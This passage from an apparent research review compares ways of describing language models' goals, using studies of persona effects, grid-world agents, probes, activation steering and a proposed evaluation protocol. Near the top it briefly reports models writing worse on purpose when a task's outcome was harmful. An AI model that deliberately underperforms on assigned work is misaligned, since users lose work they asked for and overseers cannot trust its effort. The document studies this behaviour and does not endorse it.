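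This counts against a single utility function that governs both choices and effort. It fits an agent whose goals depend on context, so that it ranks outcomes when asked directly and tries to write well when given a writing task. It also fits an agent that uses heuristics triggered by words such as "world-class". A single goal of doing what the user asks would explain most of the results too, because the sponsor's choice of charity doesn't change the assignment. The models might have written worse when the outcome was harmful because they were averse to harm, or because of a habit left over from being trained to refuse. The experiment doesn't separate these explanations.

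### Persona effects on new questions and new wordings

A context-dependent utility is most useful if we can learn how a persona changes a model's answers and apply that to new cases. In *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this for 57 attributes, including age, values and health. They gave a model the same question under two prompts that differed in one attribute, such as high or low risk tolerance, and measured how much the odds of its answer changed.

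They then compared seven pairs of models from before and after post-training, and found that training changes different persona effects by different factors. In OLMo-3, an early stage of post-training strengthened the effect in 157 of 171 combinations of attribute and task type, but weakened the effect of gender in all three task types. Fitting a separate factor for each combination on 181 questions improved predictions on 45 new ones, though the improvement was small and was significant in only two of the seven pairs. In OLMo-3, where it was largest, the typical error in the log odds fell from 1.054 to 1.010.

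Zhou and colleagues found that persona effects were predictable, but the factors did not carry over well to other models. When the researchers borrowed factors from another pair and adjusted only their overall strength, predictions were worse than with one uniform factor in 40 of 42 cases. When they reworded the prompt, factors fitted to the new wording predicted better than the old ones in all six pairs tested. The old factors often remained useful when only the examples in the prompt changed.

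The success on new questions favours any description that takes the context into account over one that ignores it. The difficulty with reworded prompts counts somewhat against the idea that a model extracts a goal from a persona's description and pursues it, since a goal shouldn't depend on phrasing. Heuristics triggered by particular words would explain the difficulty more easily. But some of the reworded prompts also changed the perspective from which the model answered, which may have changed their meaning. The study covers opinions, judgements and decisions on paper, so it gives only indirect evidence about goals.

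### A language model in a grid world

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, combined behavioural tests with a search for the goal inside the network. They had GPT-OSS-20B move to a goal square on a grid given as text. The model made more mistakes on larger grids and on grids with more walls, but it did equally well when they reflected or rotated the grid, or swapped the start and the goal. This suggests that the model reads its goal from the grid rather than habitually moving in a certain direction.

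The results were different when the key was useless. In some grids the model needed a key to open a door, and it always collected the key and reached the goal. When the researchers removed the door, it still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves took it closer to the key. They suggest that the model associates keys with progress in games. The best description may therefore be a goal from the prompt plus a heuristic about keys. A small permanent reward for collecting keys would also fit, and we could test that by making the detour longer. If the model has such a reward, it should give up the key once the detour is long enough to outweigh it.

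Probes trained to reconstruct the grid from the model's activations recovered the rough location of the model and the goal, but not the details of the walls. Of the moves that were wrong on the real grid, 57.9% on average would have been right on the reconstructed one. Some mistakes may therefore come from an inaccurate internal map rather than from a failure to pursue the goal. Part of that 57.9% could be chance, though, because two of the four directions are often equally good on an open grid, so even an incorrect reconstruction would make some wrong moves look right.

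The intervention was much less successful. The researchers replaced the model's activations with ones from a grid where the goal or the model was in a different place. This changed the model's moves only when they replaced the activations in every layer at once. Changing a single layer had no effect at the places where the probes worked.

A follow-up study found a similar gap. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, used the same model in a grid with a key and a door. They fitted one value to each state by IRL, which predicted 45.2% of held-out moves after the model had reasoned and 29.2% before, when guessing would get 25%. They then tried to change its moves directly:

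- When they replaced the model's written reasoning with reasoning from another situation, it gave a probability of 60–67% to the move that went with the borrowed text, and 13–17% to the move it had originally made.
- When they added a steering vector for a particular move to its activations, it made that move in 3.6% of cases, exactly as often as with a random vector.
- When they replaced the activations for the last 12 pieces of its reasoning, it made the intended move in 20.8% of cases at the best layer.

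The study can't establish which description is right, because the borrowed reasoning contained a plan as well as any goal, and a new plan could change the next move under all four descriptions. It does show that we can't assume a representation controls behaviour just because a probe can read it. Okcu and colleagues add that failing to steer a representation doesn't prove that the model never uses it.

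### A protocol for comparing the descriptions

None of these studies compares all four descriptions on the same data and then intervenes. A reader with access to a model's weights could do so as follows.

1. Choose 100 tasks and 30 personas, and write each persona's prompt in three wordings. Rate the personas on a few traits, such as kindness and diligence, before seeing any choices.
2. Have the model choose between pairs of tasks in both orders. Ask several questions in each conversation and record which answers came together. Repeat some questions to find out how much of the variation is noise.
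3. Fit the descriptions to 20 of the personas and two of the wordings. Keep the other ten personas, the third wording and a few topics for testing.
4. Fit a single utility function, a utility function that depends on the persona's traits, a mixture of several utility functions, and a habit baseline. The baseline predicts each choice directly from the prompt and the two tasks, without having to give any task a consistent score.
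5. Score the predictions on the contexts you kept back, in bits per choice. Do this once with no information from the new context, and once after giving every description the same 20 choices from it.
6. Attach the preferred outcomes to real work, or block the usual way of reaching them, and see whether the descriptions still predict what the model does.

The second round of scoring in step 5 matters because inferring which of the mixture's sets of preferences is active requires some observed choices. Giving all the descriptions the same choices keeps any one from looking better merely because it had more information, a problem Zhou and colleagues found when they tried to reuse persona effects.

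| Result in new contexts | What it would mean |
|---|---|
| The single utility function predicts as well as the others | The personas tested don't change these preferences, though an untested one still might |
| The trait-based utility function does best with no choices from the new context | The model turns descriptions into preferences by a rule that carries over, so it makes sense to treat the goal as an input |
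| The mixture does best, but only after seeing some choices | The model has a few recurring sets of preferences, and the traits don't reveal which one is active |
| The habit baseline does best | The choices depend on wording or on particular pairs in a way that no consistent utility function captures |
| Several descriptions do equally well | The data don't separate them, so use the shortest until you find a context where they disagree |
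| All of them fail | Behaviour in the tested contexts tells us little about new ones |

With enough data, the habit baseline can imitate the other three, so a tie with it favours the simpler description. The trait-based utility function can also fail because we chose the wrong traits. Before concluding that no rule exists, it is worth trying a second set of traits and testing it on personas that were not used to choose it.

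The last step is to find a direction in the activations that predicts preferences under the first 20 personas, then change it under the other ten, using a random direction of the same size for comparison. If the change makes the model favour the chosen task under all ten, the personas probably share a way of representing preferences. If changing a different representation replaces one persona's whole ranking with another's, that representation acts as a switch. If an edit works only under one persona or for one kind of task, a contextual heuristic or a separate set of preferences is more likely. An effect on tasks that share only their place in that persona's ranking would point to separate preferences.

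If the edit changes which task the model picks but not how hard it works or which route it takes around an obstacle, we have probably found part of the mechanism for answering questions about preferences rather than a goal that guides the model's actions. If the edit has no effect, we should keep whichever description predicted best but make no claim about how the network implements it.
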